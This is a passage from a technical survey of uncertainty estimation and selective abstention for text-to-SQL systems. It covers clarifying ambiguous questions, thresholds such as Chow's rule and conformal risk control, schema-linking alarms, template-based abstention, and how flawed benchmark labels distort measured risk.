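|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 0.550 | 0.627 |
| SituatedQA | 0.567 | 0.641 |
| Clinical, prepared readings | 0.600 | 0.762 |
| Clinical, generated readings | 0.687 | 0.648 |

The large gain with prepared clinical readings depends on the researchers' choice of τ = 10, which hurts ordinary entropy. With τ = 2, the two scores are almost equal, at 0.742 and 0.746. The instability score was worse than ordinary entropy in three of four tests with Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model, which tended to repeat its errors. With generated readings, ordinary entropy was slightly ahead, but the difference could be due to chance.

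The models were right 95.6% of the time in that last test, which left 95 errors in 2,180 cases. Splitting both scores at their medians gave these error rates:

| | Low instability | High instability |
|---|---|---|
| Low ambiguity | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| High ambiguity | 3.3% | 8.9% |

Reviewing only the answers where both scores are high would catch 51% of the errors while checking a quarter of the answers. Showing that two scores are better than one would require comparing this result with reviewing the quarter of answers that have the highest ordinary entropy.

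The separation thus helps predict where errors occur, but the study didn't test whether it identifies the right remedy by asking users to clarify the questions with high ambiguity scores and measuring how many errors disappeared. The researchers had a model rewrite each question according to its most plausible reading, using defaults such as counting unique patients. Accuracy rose from 94.7% to 95.4% without retrieved reference material in the prompt, but fell from 96.9% to 95.6% with it.

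### When to ask the user

*AmbiSQL* (2025) turns each ambiguity it detects into a multiple-choice question. For "Which city is the largest one?", the user could choose between area and population, supply another meaning or skip the question. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) derives a probability for each reading from the model's uncertainty. If two readings each have a probability of 0.5, the user's choice provides one bit of information. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the expected gain is only 0.08 bits, so asking would seem hardly worthwhile. Skewed probabilities like those of the models in AmbiQT could therefore stop a system from asking when it should.

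Comparing results avoids relying on these probabilities, but two readings may return the same result by accident. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) gives the example of three completed orders worth $100 in total and a pending order with no recorded amount. SQL's `SUM` skips the missing amount, so the total is $100 whether or not pending orders count. If someone later enters $50 for the pending order, the total becomes $150 with pending orders and stays $100 without them. AIR would have dropped one of these readings because their original totals matched.

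Such accidents are common in AmbiQT. Liang and colleagues swapped two values in one column for 1,206 pairs of reference queries, and 424 pairs that had returned the same results before the swap returned different results after it. The difference between the queries matters little for a single answer from complete and correct data, but it matters if the company saves the query for a monthly report or later corrects its records.

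AskWise runs the possible queries on several plausible corrections of the data. It asks the user about a choice only after finding two runs that differ in that choice alone and return different answers. In a simulation with 120 sales tasks, it asked 0.84 questions per case on average and always gave the right answer. Running one query without asking gave a wrong answer in 30% of cases, while asking about every choice took four questions per case, and 79% of those were irrelevant. The simulated users always answered truthfully, and the correct reading was always among the candidates. With real users, AskWise would depend on a model to propose that reading.

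## Deciding when to withhold an answer

When an answer is doubtful and the system can't ask the user what the question means or have an expert check the query, it has to either return the answer or withhold it. The better choice depends on how likely the answer is to be correct and how much harm a wrong one would do.

### The threshold for a known cost of error

Under TrustSQL's Reliability Score, with its penalty λ for each mistake, returning an answer that is correct with probability p has an expected score of

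```
p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ
```

Refusing an answerable question scores 0, so returning the answer is at least as good when

```
p ≥ λ / (1 + λ)
```

The threshold is 0.5 for λ = 1, 0.8 for λ = 4 and 0.9 for λ = 9. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) uses losses instead of points, with 0 for a correct answer, 1 for abstaining and 1 + λ for a wrong answer. Each loss is 1 minus the corresponding score, so the threshold is the same. This threshold rule is a form of Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, whose work in 1957 and 1970 studied when a character-recognition system should reject an input.

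Earning a point for refusing an unanswerable question slightly raises the threshold for answering. If a question has probability u of being unanswerable, refusing has an expected score of u, and the threshold becomes (λ + u) / (1 + λ). With λ = 4 and u = 0.1, it rises from 0.80 to 0.82.

### When calibration matters

Chow's rule compares a confidence score with a fixed threshold, so the confidence score has to be a calibrated probability. Suppose again that a model writes ten queries, seven of them correct, and assigns each a confidence of 95%. With λ = 9, the threshold is 0.9, so the system returns all ten and scores 7 − 3 × 9 = −20. If it first rescales the confidence to 70%, it returns none and scores 0.

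Small calibration errors matter near the threshold. The other scoring method in that example gave 90% to seven queries, of which six were correct. With λ = 9, returning all seven gives a total score of 6 − 9 = −3, because their accuracy is 86% rather than 90%. With λ = 4, the total is 6 − 4 = 2.

A fixed-coverage rule returns a set share of answers, such as the 70% with the highest scores. The scores need to rank the answers well but don't have to be accurate probabilities. This suits a team that can review a fixed number of answers per day, but it doesn't limit errors. If next month's questions are harder, the system will return the same share of answers and more of them will be wrong.

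### Entropy filters on unfamiliar questions

Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, tested filters that reject doubtful queries when the test questions differ from the training questions. They scored each query by its most uncertain token:

```
H = −sum of p_v × log p_v, over all tokens v that could come next
u = the largest H in the query
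```

If a model is evenly split between `*` and `DISTINCT`, the entropy H at that token is log 2, or 0.69. If it gives one option 99% and the other 1%, H is 0.06. The even split would therefore set the score for the whole query, even if the model were nearly certain of every other token.

The models were T5-large, T5-3B and two versions of Llama 3 8B, one fully fine-tuned and one trained with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights. The fifth system, DAIL-SQL, prompts GPT-4 with example queries. GPT-4's full token probabilities were not available, so Somov and Tutubalina used the average log-probability instead.

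One study compared three filters for deciding when to withhold an answer. The first rejects queries whose score passes a fixed threshold. The second uses logistic regression and rejects a query if its estimated probability of error exceeds 0.5, which is Chow's rule with λ = 1. The third, a Gaussian mixture, fits two bell curves to the scores, one for correct queries and one for errors, and assigns each query to the more likely curve.

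On average, the threshold and the logistic regression each caught about 87% of the errors, while the mixture caught 80% but rejected fewer correct queries. The first two match because a logistic regression on a single score is equivalent to a threshold on that score. The mixture uses the same score, so it may reject fewer correct queries mostly because its cut-off is more lenient.

Three of the four tests used PAUQ, a cleaned version of Spider in which 231 queries return an empty result, compared with 1,665 in the original. Relative to the training set, one of these tests had new databases, one had new query structures, and one had longer queries. The fourth test used EHRSQL, which includes unanswerable questions. The table shows results for T5-3B with the Gaussian mixture. Coverage and selective risk are calculated from the published rates.

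| Test | Accuracy before filtering | Errors caught | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New databases | 70.9% | 81.6% | 57% or 32% | 9% or 17% |
| New query structures | 73.8% | 60.8% | 76% or 51% | 14% or 20% |
| Longer queries | 28.2% | 85.2% | 26% or 22% | 40% or 49% |
| EHRSQL | 71.2% | 91.9% | 71% or 65% | 3% or 4% |

The two values come from two definitions of "false discovery rate" in the paper. The text defines it as the share of rejected queries that were correct, which gives the first value. The results table subtracts it from accuracy, which makes sense only if it is a share of all questions, and this gives the second value. The first definition seems more likely. Under the second, in the test with new query structures, the filter would have rejected 98% of DAIL-SQL's correct queries but only 87% of its wrong ones, which is worse than rejecting queries at random.

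The filter worked well on EHRSQL under either definition. On longer queries, it caught 85% of the errors, but at least 40% of the answers it let through were still wrong because the model had been wrong on 72% of the questions. Judging the reliability of the remaining answers therefore requires the original error rate as well as the share of errors caught.

These tests were also easier for the filters than a new database would be in practice, because Somov and Tutubalina fitted each filter on part of the shifted test data and evaluated it on the rest. A company that has just connected a new database wouldn't have those examples to fit a filter on.

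Somov and Tutubalina attribute the T5 models' better results to better calibration, but their Brier scores suggest that ranking matters more. The first column below shows the average Brier score over the four tests when every answer in a test is given the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy on that test.

| Model | Overall accuracy as the score | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
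|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 0.211 | 0.121 | 0.117 |
| T5-3B | 0.202 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| Llama 3 8B, LoRA | 0.215 | 0.216 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3 8B, fully fine-tuned | 0.217 | 0.190 | 0.175 |
| DAIL-SQL | 0.193 | 0.160 | 0.152 |

After rescaling, most of the remaining difference comes from how well the score separates correct queries from wrong ones. Entropy roughly halves the Brier score for T5, but for Llama with LoRA, entropy with Platt scaling does no better than predicting the overall accuracy for every query.

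The filters were generally better at catching irrelevant questions than wrong queries, but T5-3B's filter caught both fairly well. Somov and Tutubalina did not find that wrong queries were easier to catch when they were longer or used more tables and columns, although they had expected this.

### Detecting doubtful choices during schema linking

*Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents RTS, a system that checks for model uncertainty before any SQL is written. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Deepseek model lists the tables and columns that a question needs, and a second model writes the query from that list.

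Token probabilities were of little use here because, after fine-tuning, the linking model gave nearly all its tokens a probability close to 1, whether they were right or wrong. Chen and colleagues instead used the model's hidden layers, much as Wang did for financial answers.

Chen and colleagues first located where each incorrect list of tables went wrong. Suppose a hospital database has the tables `patients`, `visits` and `staff`, and a question about ward B needs only `visits`. If the model starts to write `patients`, the first token that differs from the correct list is a branching point. They replaced that token with the correct one, let the model continue and marked any later branching points in the same way. More than 90% of the incorrect lists had only one or two branching points, so a few corrections would fix most of them.

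The detector works in four steps:

1. For each layer of the model, a small neural network uses the layer's representation of a token to estimate the probability that the token is a branching point. RTS keeps the five best layers.
2. A calibration set shows how wrong each network can be. For each labelled token, the error is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true label. With 99 tokens and a permitted error rate α of 0.1, the cut-off ε is the 90th smallest error.
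3. For a new token, each network keeps every label with a probability of at least 1 − ε. If ε is 0.7, a network that gives "branching point" 0.35 and "normal" 0.65 keeps both labels.
4. RTS goes through the five networks in random order and keeps a label only if at least half of the networks so far have kept it at every stage. It raises an alarm if "branching point" remains.

This is a form of conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to build sets of labels that contain the true one with a chosen probability. Each network's set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. The combined set contains it with probability at least 1 − 2α, or 80% here, even if the networks tend to make the same mistakes.

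The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it averages over all tokens. If one token in 50 is a branching point, a detector that never raises an alarm is still right about 98% of tokens. A list also has several tokens, so errors can add up. The evidence that RTS catches branching points comes from the tests, where it caught more than the target share (1 − α) of them at every level tried.

The next table shows RTS's results on BIRD when it stopped at every alarm and when another fine-tuned Deepseek model could overrule an alarm. The last column is calculated from the others.

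| List | Correct without abstention | Errors avoided | Correct lists withheld | Wrong among lists returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 79.7% | 19.1% | 12.8% | 1.8% |
| Columns | 75.3% | 22.0% | 13.5% | 4.1% |
| Tables, with second model | 79.7% | 10.9% | 2.2% | 10.8% |
| Columns, with second model | 75.3% | 14.3% | 6.0% | 13.0% |

RTS caught about nine in ten linking errors, but roughly 40% of its abstentions were unnecessary. The second model removed many of these unnecessary abstentions but let through many more errors. Chen and colleagues report slightly better accuracy for the returned lists, such as 97.4% for columns instead of 95.9%. Their other figures fit the 97.4% only if abstentions count as correct, which would make it 1 minus the marginal risk, not 1 minus the selective risk.

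### Asking a person about tables and columns

RTS can also ask the user for help when it raises an alarm. It identifies the doubtful token's table and asks whether that table is relevant. If not, the user names the right table and the model continues from there. On BIRD, RTS raised the alarm for about a third of the questions, and the resulting lists of tables were correct about 96% of the time. These results assume that the user always answers correctly.

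The help improved the final SQL. On BIRD, CodeS 15B wrote correct queries 65.2% of the time with these lists, compared with 58.5% for the best published result with the same model. Dave and colleagues call selective abstention with a small model a competitive alternative to scaling because it nearly matched a much larger model, although the larger model was tested without such help.

CodeS reached only 66.3% accuracy even when given the reference lists of tables and columns, so about a third of its queries were wrong for reasons that RTS doesn't address. In the ward B example, a correct list would contain `visits`, `patient_id` and `ward`, but the model could still write `COUNT(*)`.

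In a small study, Chen and colleagues gave 100 of the system's questions to ten students who knew SQL and ten who didn't. With answers from the students who didn't know SQL, 93.3% of the column lists were correct, compared with 95.8% for those who did. On the hardest questions, the students who didn't know SQL correctly judged whether a column was relevant 89% of the time. Column names such as `T-BIL`, for total bilirubin, are difficult to understand without a description.

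*Reliable End-to-End Text-to-SQL Generation*, a short paper by the same researchers at the 2026 EDBT database conference, covers the whole process. Their University of Toronto project page, *About Reliable Text to SQL*, describes the goal of abstaining during schema linking and also while the model writes SQL, which would be the stage to catch the ward B error.

### Setting a threshold with conformal risk control

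Labelled questions can also set a threshold for the final answer, even when the scores aren't calibrated probabilities. Conformal risk control starts with n questions that the system has answered and someone has marked. For a target α, the system uses the lowest threshold t that satisfies

```
(wrong answers with a score of at least t + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α
```

Here the 1 is added to the number of wrong answers, not to t, to account for the new question. Ideally, the threshold would be chosen from all n + 1 questions, including the new one, so that at most α(n + 1) wrong answers pass. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the chance that its answer is wrong and passes would be at most α. Because it isn't known whether the new answer is right, the system counts it as a wrong answer that passes, which adds the 1. The resulting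 threshold is at least as strict as the ideal one, so the α limit still holds.

Suppose that a hospital has 99 labelled questions and a target of 10%:

| Threshold | Answers returned | Wrong answers | (Wrong + 1) / 100 | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 16 | 0.17 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 60 | 9 | 0.10 | 15% |
| 0.9 | 40 | 4 | 0.05 | 10% |

If these are the only possible thresholds, the system uses 0.7. The method guarantees that at most 10% of all questions will get a wrong answer on average, but 15% of the answers the manager sees in this sample are wrong. The guarantee covers marginal risk because a stricter threshold can never increase the number of wrong answers returned, though it can increase their share if it removes a larger proportion of the correct answers than of the wrong ones. Liu and colleagues therefore describe conformal risk control as a method for losses that change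 in only one direction, and point to the learn-then-test framework for more general risks.

The two risks are easy to confuse. The theorem in *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026), a paper on robot control, is worded as a limit on failures among the actions the robot carries out, but its formula limits failures among all decisions. The paper uses a slightly stricter version of the same rule, limiting the observed share of failures to α − 1/(n + 1). Under either version, the smallest possible target α is 1/(n + 1), or 1% with 99 questions.

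The promise is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses the same name for a stronger promise: with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the selective risk is at most α. This is the same kind of guarantee as Richardson's certificate. The simplest of Kotte's tests for a threshold is

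```
observed selective risk + sqrt(log(2/δ) / (2m)) ≤ α
```

where m is the number of calibration answers above the threshold. For δ = 0.1 and m = 200, the square root is 0.087, so a 10% target requires an observed risk of no more than 1.3%. With 1,000 answers, 6.1% is enough. Kotte also tests two bounds that take account of how much the losses vary, which usually need fewer labels for strict targets.

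### When new questions differ from the calibration set

Both kinds of guarantee hold only if new questions resemble the calibration set. A threshold set on questions about hospital visits may not suit the hospital's new pharmacy database, where the model could make more mistakes or give higher scores to wrong answers. Ramachandran and Sarawagi saw the same problem with shared rescaling curves. The calibration labels must also be accurate, because a labeling method that counts some wrong queries as correct will set the threshold too low.

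Kotte tested thresholds calibrated on one dataset and used on another, though not with text-to-SQL. They missed a 10% risk target in 14 of 16 cases. The cases were difficult, since the models were wrong 40% to 84% of the time on the new data. Kotte also tried adjusting the threshold after each returned answer, which failed just as often. But the rule printed in the paper lowers the threshold when too many answers are wrong, which would let more wrong answers through, so it is unclear what this failure shows.

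A monitor that received the correct answer to every question as feedback, including questions on which it abstained, met the target in all 16 cases by abstaining whenever it could not certify the risk. Kotte proves that a system that ever answers can't guarantee the target under every possible change if it gets feedback only on the answers it returns. A hospital that wanted this guarantee would therefore have to check withheld queries too.

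### The minimum share of answers to withhold

If a model is wrong too often, even a perfect confidence score can't avoid frequent abstention. Let μ be the share of wrong answers before any abstention, α the target selective risk and a the share of questions on which the system abstains. In the best case, every abstention falls on a wrong answer, leaving μ − a wrong answers among the 1 − a returned. The target then requires

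```
(μ − a) / (1 − a) ≤ α,   so   a ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)
```

With μ = 0.40 and α = 0.10, the system must abstain on a third of the questions. Of 300 answers, 120 are wrong. Withholding 100 of these leaves 20 wrong answers among the remaining 200, or 10%.

Kotte proves this bound for selective risk, in a more general form that allows partly wrong answers. For a marginal target, μ − a only has to fall to α, so the minimum a would be μ − α, or 30% in the same example. Conformal risk control in its usual form bounds marginal risk, so the 30% minimum applies there.

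More accurate models have to withhold far fewer answers. The table gives the minimum for the example above, for the top accuracy on BIRD's leaderboard in August 2026 (82%), and for the accuracy Zhu and Choi reached on corrected questions (93%).

| Accuracy | 10% target | 5% target | 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 37% | 39% |
| 82% | 9% | 14% | 17% |
| 93% | 0% | 2% | 6% |

A system that uses a real uncertainty score has to abstain far more often than one with a perfect score, because it also rejects correct answers. In Richardson's test, where 45.1% of the queries were correct, a perfect score could have let the system answer 56% of the questions with a selective risk of 20%. The best combination of signals let it answer 9%. Somov and Tutubalina's filter abstained on at least 74% of the longer queries and still left a selective risk of 40% or more. With a perfect score, the system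 could have reduced that risk to 10% by abstaining on 69%.

Kotte shows that imperfect ranking accounts for this whole gap when each answer is either right or wrong. A developer can compute the minimum from a few hundred marked answers before choosing a confidence score. If the minimum is unacceptable, only a more accurate model or a looser target will help.

### Refusing without a confidence score

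In *Never the Number*, Wu (2026) argues that a system shouldn't depend on confidence scores to decide when to refuse. With statistical abstention, the system produces an answer and then estimates whether to trust it. With what Wu calls structural abstention, the system can express only questions that someone has prepared in advance, and it declines everything else.

Wu led the development of such a system at Apple, where sales staff used it for about two years. People who knew the data wrote a few thousand question templates, each with a fixed way to build the SQL. A language model could help users complete a vague request, but it didn't write the query. Before running the query, the system restated the question for the user to confirm.

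This design can catch requests that have no single correct answer. One user asked for sales at premium-tier and standard authorized stores in a city. Some stores belonged to both groups, so adding the two totals would have counted them twice. The system had no template for the combination and asked the user to choose one group. A text-to-SQL model might have returned a plausible total instead.

Wu recommends structural abstention when users can't check the SQL, their questions follow a few recurring patterns, and errors do more harm than refusals. Wu considers a language model the better tool for an analyst who reads SQL and constantly asks new questions.

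Some uncertainty remains in the ward B question because someone has to decide whether the template for "patients" counts people or stays, and a mistake there would give the same wrong answer every time. The confirmation helps only if it says which one the query counts. A manager who wants stays would probably accept "How many patients were on ward B?" but not "How many different people were on ward B?" Any text-to-SQL system could display the second sentence, but with a template, someone can check beforehand that the sentence matches the query.

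Wu's system still relies partly on scores, because it chooses a template partly by its similarity to the user's sentence. It may therefore offer a question close to the one the user asked, and the user may accept it without noticing the difference. Wu acknowledges that users may confirm carelessly and that a badly written template causes errors without warning.

The case study provides little evidence that the approach works better. It reports no accuracy or coverage figures, and Wu didn't record how many requests ended in an answer, a clarifying question or a refusal. Nobody has tested the central claim, that users notice more of the errors. Apple was also moving to a system in which a language model looks up the relevant names and writes the SQL itself. Wu sees this as support for the design because the database still does the arithmetic, but the model now determines which number the user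 receives, and according to Wu's own comparison, that system fails by giving fluent wrong answers.

Wu also cites a score of 21.3% on Spider 2.0 as evidence that company databases are too hard for language models. Later scores above 90% weaken that argument, although the leading systems still don't mark which of their answers are wrong.

The choice between the two approaches depends on λ, the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a template system answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 1 wrong, while a text-to-SQL system with a confidence threshold answers 90 and gets 7 wrong. Their scores are 59 − λ and 83 − 7λ, which are equal at λ = 4. The template system is better when λ is higher. Wu suggests combining them, with templates for the questions they cover and a language model with statistical abstention for the rest. Users would then need to know which system produced each answer.

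## How correctness labels change measured confidence

Conformal risk control, ECE, AUROC and selective risk all require answers labeled right or wrong. In text-to-SQL research, a program usually assigns these labels by execution accuracy on one database. It can accept a wrong query or reject a right one, and either mistake changes how good a confidence score appears.

Even one mistake can matter a great deal. In the earlier example with ten queries, one method gave 90% to six correct queries and one wrong one, and 40% to one correct query and two wrong ones. Suppose that the program accepts one of the three wrong queries:

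| Wrong query accepted | Measured accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Selective risk at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.05 | 0.76 | 14% |
| The one scored at 90% | 80% | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0% |
| One of the two scored at 40% | 80% | 0.11 | 0.63 | 14% |

The same number of labeling mistakes can raise or lower AUROC, depending on the confidence scores of the mislabeled answers. *Rethinking Correctness for Uncertainty Estimation in Clinical Prediction with Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about medical models.

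*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) analyses these effects by splitting AUROC according to the true marks and the given ones. If the marking mistakes have nothing to do with the score, the split simplifies to

```
measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)
```

where a is the share of accepted answers that are really right and b is the share of rejected answers that are really wrong. With a and b both at 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 would measure 0.74. Random mistakes like these make a useful score look worse than it is. Mistakes that depend on the score can make it look better, as in the second row of the table.

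### Test suites

If the hospital's shipped database lacked the 19 March visit, both ward B queries would return 2 and the program would accept both. If the database included even one returning patient, the program would reject the query that counts visits.

Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, proposed building databases that contain such cases. Their method has three steps:

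1. Make many small changes to the reference query, such as replacing a column, changing `>` to `>=`, or dropping a part such as `DISTINCT`. Spider's reference queries have 94 altered versions each on average.
2. Fill databases with random rows that respect the column types and the links between tables. Mix in values from the reference query, such as `B`, and close variants of them.
3. Keep a database only if the reference query and an altered query return different results on it, and no database kept so far separates those two queries.

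The databases that remain form the test suite, and a generated query has to return the same result as the reference query on all of them. With 1,000 random databases per schema, the method separated more than 99% of the altered queries from the reference, while the shipped databases alone missed 5%. The suites have 42 databases per question on average. Running all the reference queries takes 75 minutes on one processor with the suites and about one minute with the shipped databases.

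Zhong and colleagues then used the suites to grade the output of 21 text-to-SQL systems. Grading on the shipped databases had wrongly accepted a query for 6.5% of the questions on average, ranging from 3.6% for the easiest group to 11.0% for the hardest. The researchers also read 100 queries that passed the suites but failed an older, text-based metric, and found all 100 equivalent to the reference query.

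That check didn't cover the queries that the suites reject, some of which may be acceptable because random data can break rules that real data follows. In a database of basketball results, for example, a randomly generated row might list team A as the winner but give it the lower score. A query that finds the winner by comparing scores would then fail, although it would work on real results.

### How many wrong queries one database accepts

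*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) searches directly for a database on which the two queries return different results. It translates the queries into logical constraints, and a solver looks for such a database with at most five rows per table. It then runs both queries on that database to confirm the difference. Raising the limit from one row to two exposed many more differences, but raising it beyond three exposed few more. Two rows recording visits by the same patient are enough to separate the ward B queries.

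Habibollah and Rafiei (2026), in *SynSQL*, have a language model write a database from the question and the schema, without the reference query. A generated query has to match the reference on both the original database and the new one. All three methods lower the measured accuracy of text-to-SQL systems:

| Study | Source of the extra databases | Benchmark | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points |
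|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Random rows | Spider | 6.5 on average |
| Klopfenstein and colleagues | Solver | BIRD | 9.8 to 13.5 |
| Habibollah and Rafiei | Language model | BIRD | 5.5 to 9.1 |
| Habibollah and Rafiei | Language model | Spider | 2.4 to 6.1 |
| Habibollah and Rafiei | Language model | Spider 2.0 (SQLite questions) | 3.0 to 14.1 |

GPT-5.4, the newest model in these tests, had the largest fall, from 40.0% to 25.9% on Spider 2.0, so more capable models are also affected. But the databases that the language model wrote vary in quality. For about a fifth of the BIRD and Spider 2.0 questions, even the reference query returned nothing on them.

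A fall in accuracy shows that the generated query and the reference query can give different results, but not which one is wrong. Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected 50 of the differences they found for one system. The reference query was wrong in 64% of them, the generated query was wrong in 26%, and the question was ambiguous in 10%. On 36 questions, all ten systems had passed on BIRD's database but differed from the reference on another database. The reference was wrong on 31 of these questions, and the systems were wrong on two.

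One of their examples, a real version of the ward B question, asks how many male patients with Behçet's disease had examinations in certain years and weren't admitted to hospital. The reference query counts examinations, the generated query counts distinct patients, and both return 2 on BIRD's database. Klopfenstein and colleagues call the question ambiguous because a hospital might want to know either its workload or the number of patients.

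Another approach is to have a language model grade the query. In *FLEX*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2024) found that execution accuracy often disagreed with human experts, both when it accepted queries and when it rejected them. In an early version of the paper, grading by a language model raised agreement with the experts from 0.61 to 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The version published in 2025 adds that execution accuracy tends to overrate models on the hardest questions, which fits the 11.0% that Zhong and colleagues found.

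### Errors in the reference queries

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count of faulty references. An AI agent tested each reference query step by step on the database. SQL experts then reviewed every problem it reported and searched for similar ones. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of its development set, and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0 examples with public reference queries (62.8%).

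The most common cause was a misunderstanding of the data or schema, which affected 58% of the faulty examples in both benchmarks. For instance, the reference queries for some BIRD questions about posts look up a post's editor instead of its owner. The count also includes ambiguous questions, which make up 30% of the faulty BIRD examples. This may partly explain why the count is higher than the 37% that Zhou and colleagues estimated for the whole development set.

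Jin and colleagues took 100 random questions from the development set, corrected 48 of them and ran 16 text-to-SQL systems on both versions. On average, 16.4 of a system's 100 marks changed from wrong to right and 8.0 changed from right to wrong. About a quarter of the marks therefore changed, partly because the systems received clearer questions. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. Other systems moved by up to nine places. With only 100 questions, chance would also reorder systems with similar scores.

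The correction was often to add `DISTINCT`. On two of the questions, the annotator had left it out of a count that needed it. CHESS included it and was marked wrong, while an older system, SFT CodeS-15B, made the same mistake as the annotator and was marked correct. Testing a confidence score against these labels would have rewarded low confidence in the correct query and high confidence in the wrong one.

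A test suite makes the effect of a wrong reference query worse. Suppose a question asks how many patients ward B had, but the reference query counts visits. A query that correctly counts patients passes on a database without returning patients, because the two counts are equal. It fails once the suite includes a database with a returning patient.

### One guarantee under three sets of marks

In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu and colleagues measured how much correctness labels affect a statistical guarantee. They used 508 questions from Spider-Realistic, a reworded subset of Spider, and four SQL models built on Qwen. Each model wrote 50 queries per question, and the confidence score was the share of queries in the largest group with the same execution result. They used conformal risk control to set a threshold on half of the questions, targeting 10% marginal risk, and measured the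 risk on the other half. They repeated this for 200 random splits and three sets of samples.

The first version of the system followed common practice and used the shipped database both to form the execution classes and to mark the answers. The first two columns of results show this version's risk under two sets of marks. The last column is for a rebuilt version, which used the test suite both to form the classes and to supply the marks that set the threshold.

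| Model | Shipped system, marked on the shipped database | Shipped system, marked on the suite | Suite system, marked on the suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwai-AutoSQL-32B | 9.8% | 20.0% | 9.7% |
| Kwai-AutoSQL-14B | 10.0% | 18.1% | 9.8% |
| OmniSQL-32B | 9.5% | 19.0% | 9.4% |
| XiYanSQL-32B | 9.8% | 13.0% | 10.1% |

The first two columns cover the same answers, but the measured risk roughly doubles for three of the models. The difference can't be negative, because the suite includes the shipped database and so rejects every answer that database rejects. The important result is therefore the size of the difference. The researchers also tested the thresholds on schemas not used to set them. Across both kinds of test, the difference ranged from 2.73 to 10.23 percentage points.

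The suite system meets the target mainly by answering fewer questions. In the tests shown in the table, the share of questions it answered was 14 to 17 percentage points lower for three of the models and 5 points lower for XiYanSQL.

Liu and colleagues tried six confidence scores, two of which use only token probabilities, and all six understated the risk, by 2.7 to 10.2 points. Between 3% and 11% of the answers, depending on the model, passed on the shipped database but failed on the suite. With a threshold on any of the six scores, the system still returned most of these answers, because the models were often confident in them.

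### Comparing both sets of marks with experts

Two SQL experts then judged 1,028 distinct answers from XiYanSQL and the larger Kwai model. They saw the question, the schema and the generated query, but not the reference query or any earlier label, and they had to run the generated query. They agreed on whether the answer was correct in 97.9% of cases. The table shows the shipped system's marginal risk under each set of labels, for one of the three sets of samples.

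| Model | Shipped database | Test suite | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiYanSQL-32B | 9.9% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| Kwai-AutoSQL-32B | 9.8% | 20.3% | 17.2% |

The guarantee was meant to limit risk to 10%, but the real risk was nearly twice that for both models. Marking answers against the shipped database understated the risk for both. Marking them against the suite understated it for XiYanSQL and overstated it for Kwai, so stricter marking doesn't reliably give a cautious estimate. The expert figures depend somewhat on how one treats answers that the experts couldn't classify or disagreed on. Under every treatment that Liu and colleagues tried, marking against the shipped database understated the risk by 6 to 12 percentage points.

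The suite makes many mistakes in both directions:

| | XiYanSQL-32B | Kwai-AutoSQL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the suite, wrong according to the experts | 17.7% of 407 | 15.1% of 352 |
| Rejected by the suite, wrong according to the experts | 36.8% of 57 | 36.3% of 113 |

These figures imply that the suite accepted about 72 of XiYanSQL's 93 wrong answers and 53 of Kwai's 94. By the suite's labels, XiYanSQL's accuracy on these answers is about 12 percentage points higher than Kwai's, but the experts judged both models correct about 80% of the time.

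To find out why the suite rejects so many acceptable answers, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify all four models' rejected answers in two independent runs, then used a fresh run to settle disagreements. The first column covers all rejected answers, and the second covers only those that had passed on the shipped database.

| Reason for the rejection | All 2,779 rejected answers | 521 that passed on the shipped database |
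|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 35.0% | 26.1% |
| The reference query is probably wrong | 31.9% | 20.5% |
| The question leaves the point open | 26.0% | 37.4% |
| The difference appears only on unrealistic data | 5.8% | 15.9% |
| The results contain the same information | 1.3% | 0% |

Some of the faulty references are easy to recognize. For a question about the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward, the reference query searches for the name in lower case and returns nothing, although the student is in the database. For a question about which car model saves the most gasoline, the reference query sorts fuel economy as text instead of as numbers and returns a Citroën, while the generated query returns a Mazda.

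People have checked only one of these categories, the suspected faulty references. Two other SQL experts, from the same laboratory as the researchers, examined the reference queries for 153 questions. They found a fault in 54.8% of the 73 questions that the AI had flagged, and in 20.0% of a sample of unflagged questions with rejected answers. A flag therefore makes a fault more likely but far from certain. From these results, Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of all 508 questions have a faulty reference.

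Checking only the rejected answers can be misleading. When Liu and colleagues counted a rejected answer as wrong only if the AI had called it wrong, the shipped system's measured risk for the larger Kwai model fell to 4.8%, and the guarantee looked too cautious. This correction could only lower the measured risk, because it left every accepted answer marked as right. The experts also checked accepted answers and measured a risk of 17.2%. A benchmark audit therefore needs to sample both accepted and rejected answers.

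### Agreement scores and the marks that favour them

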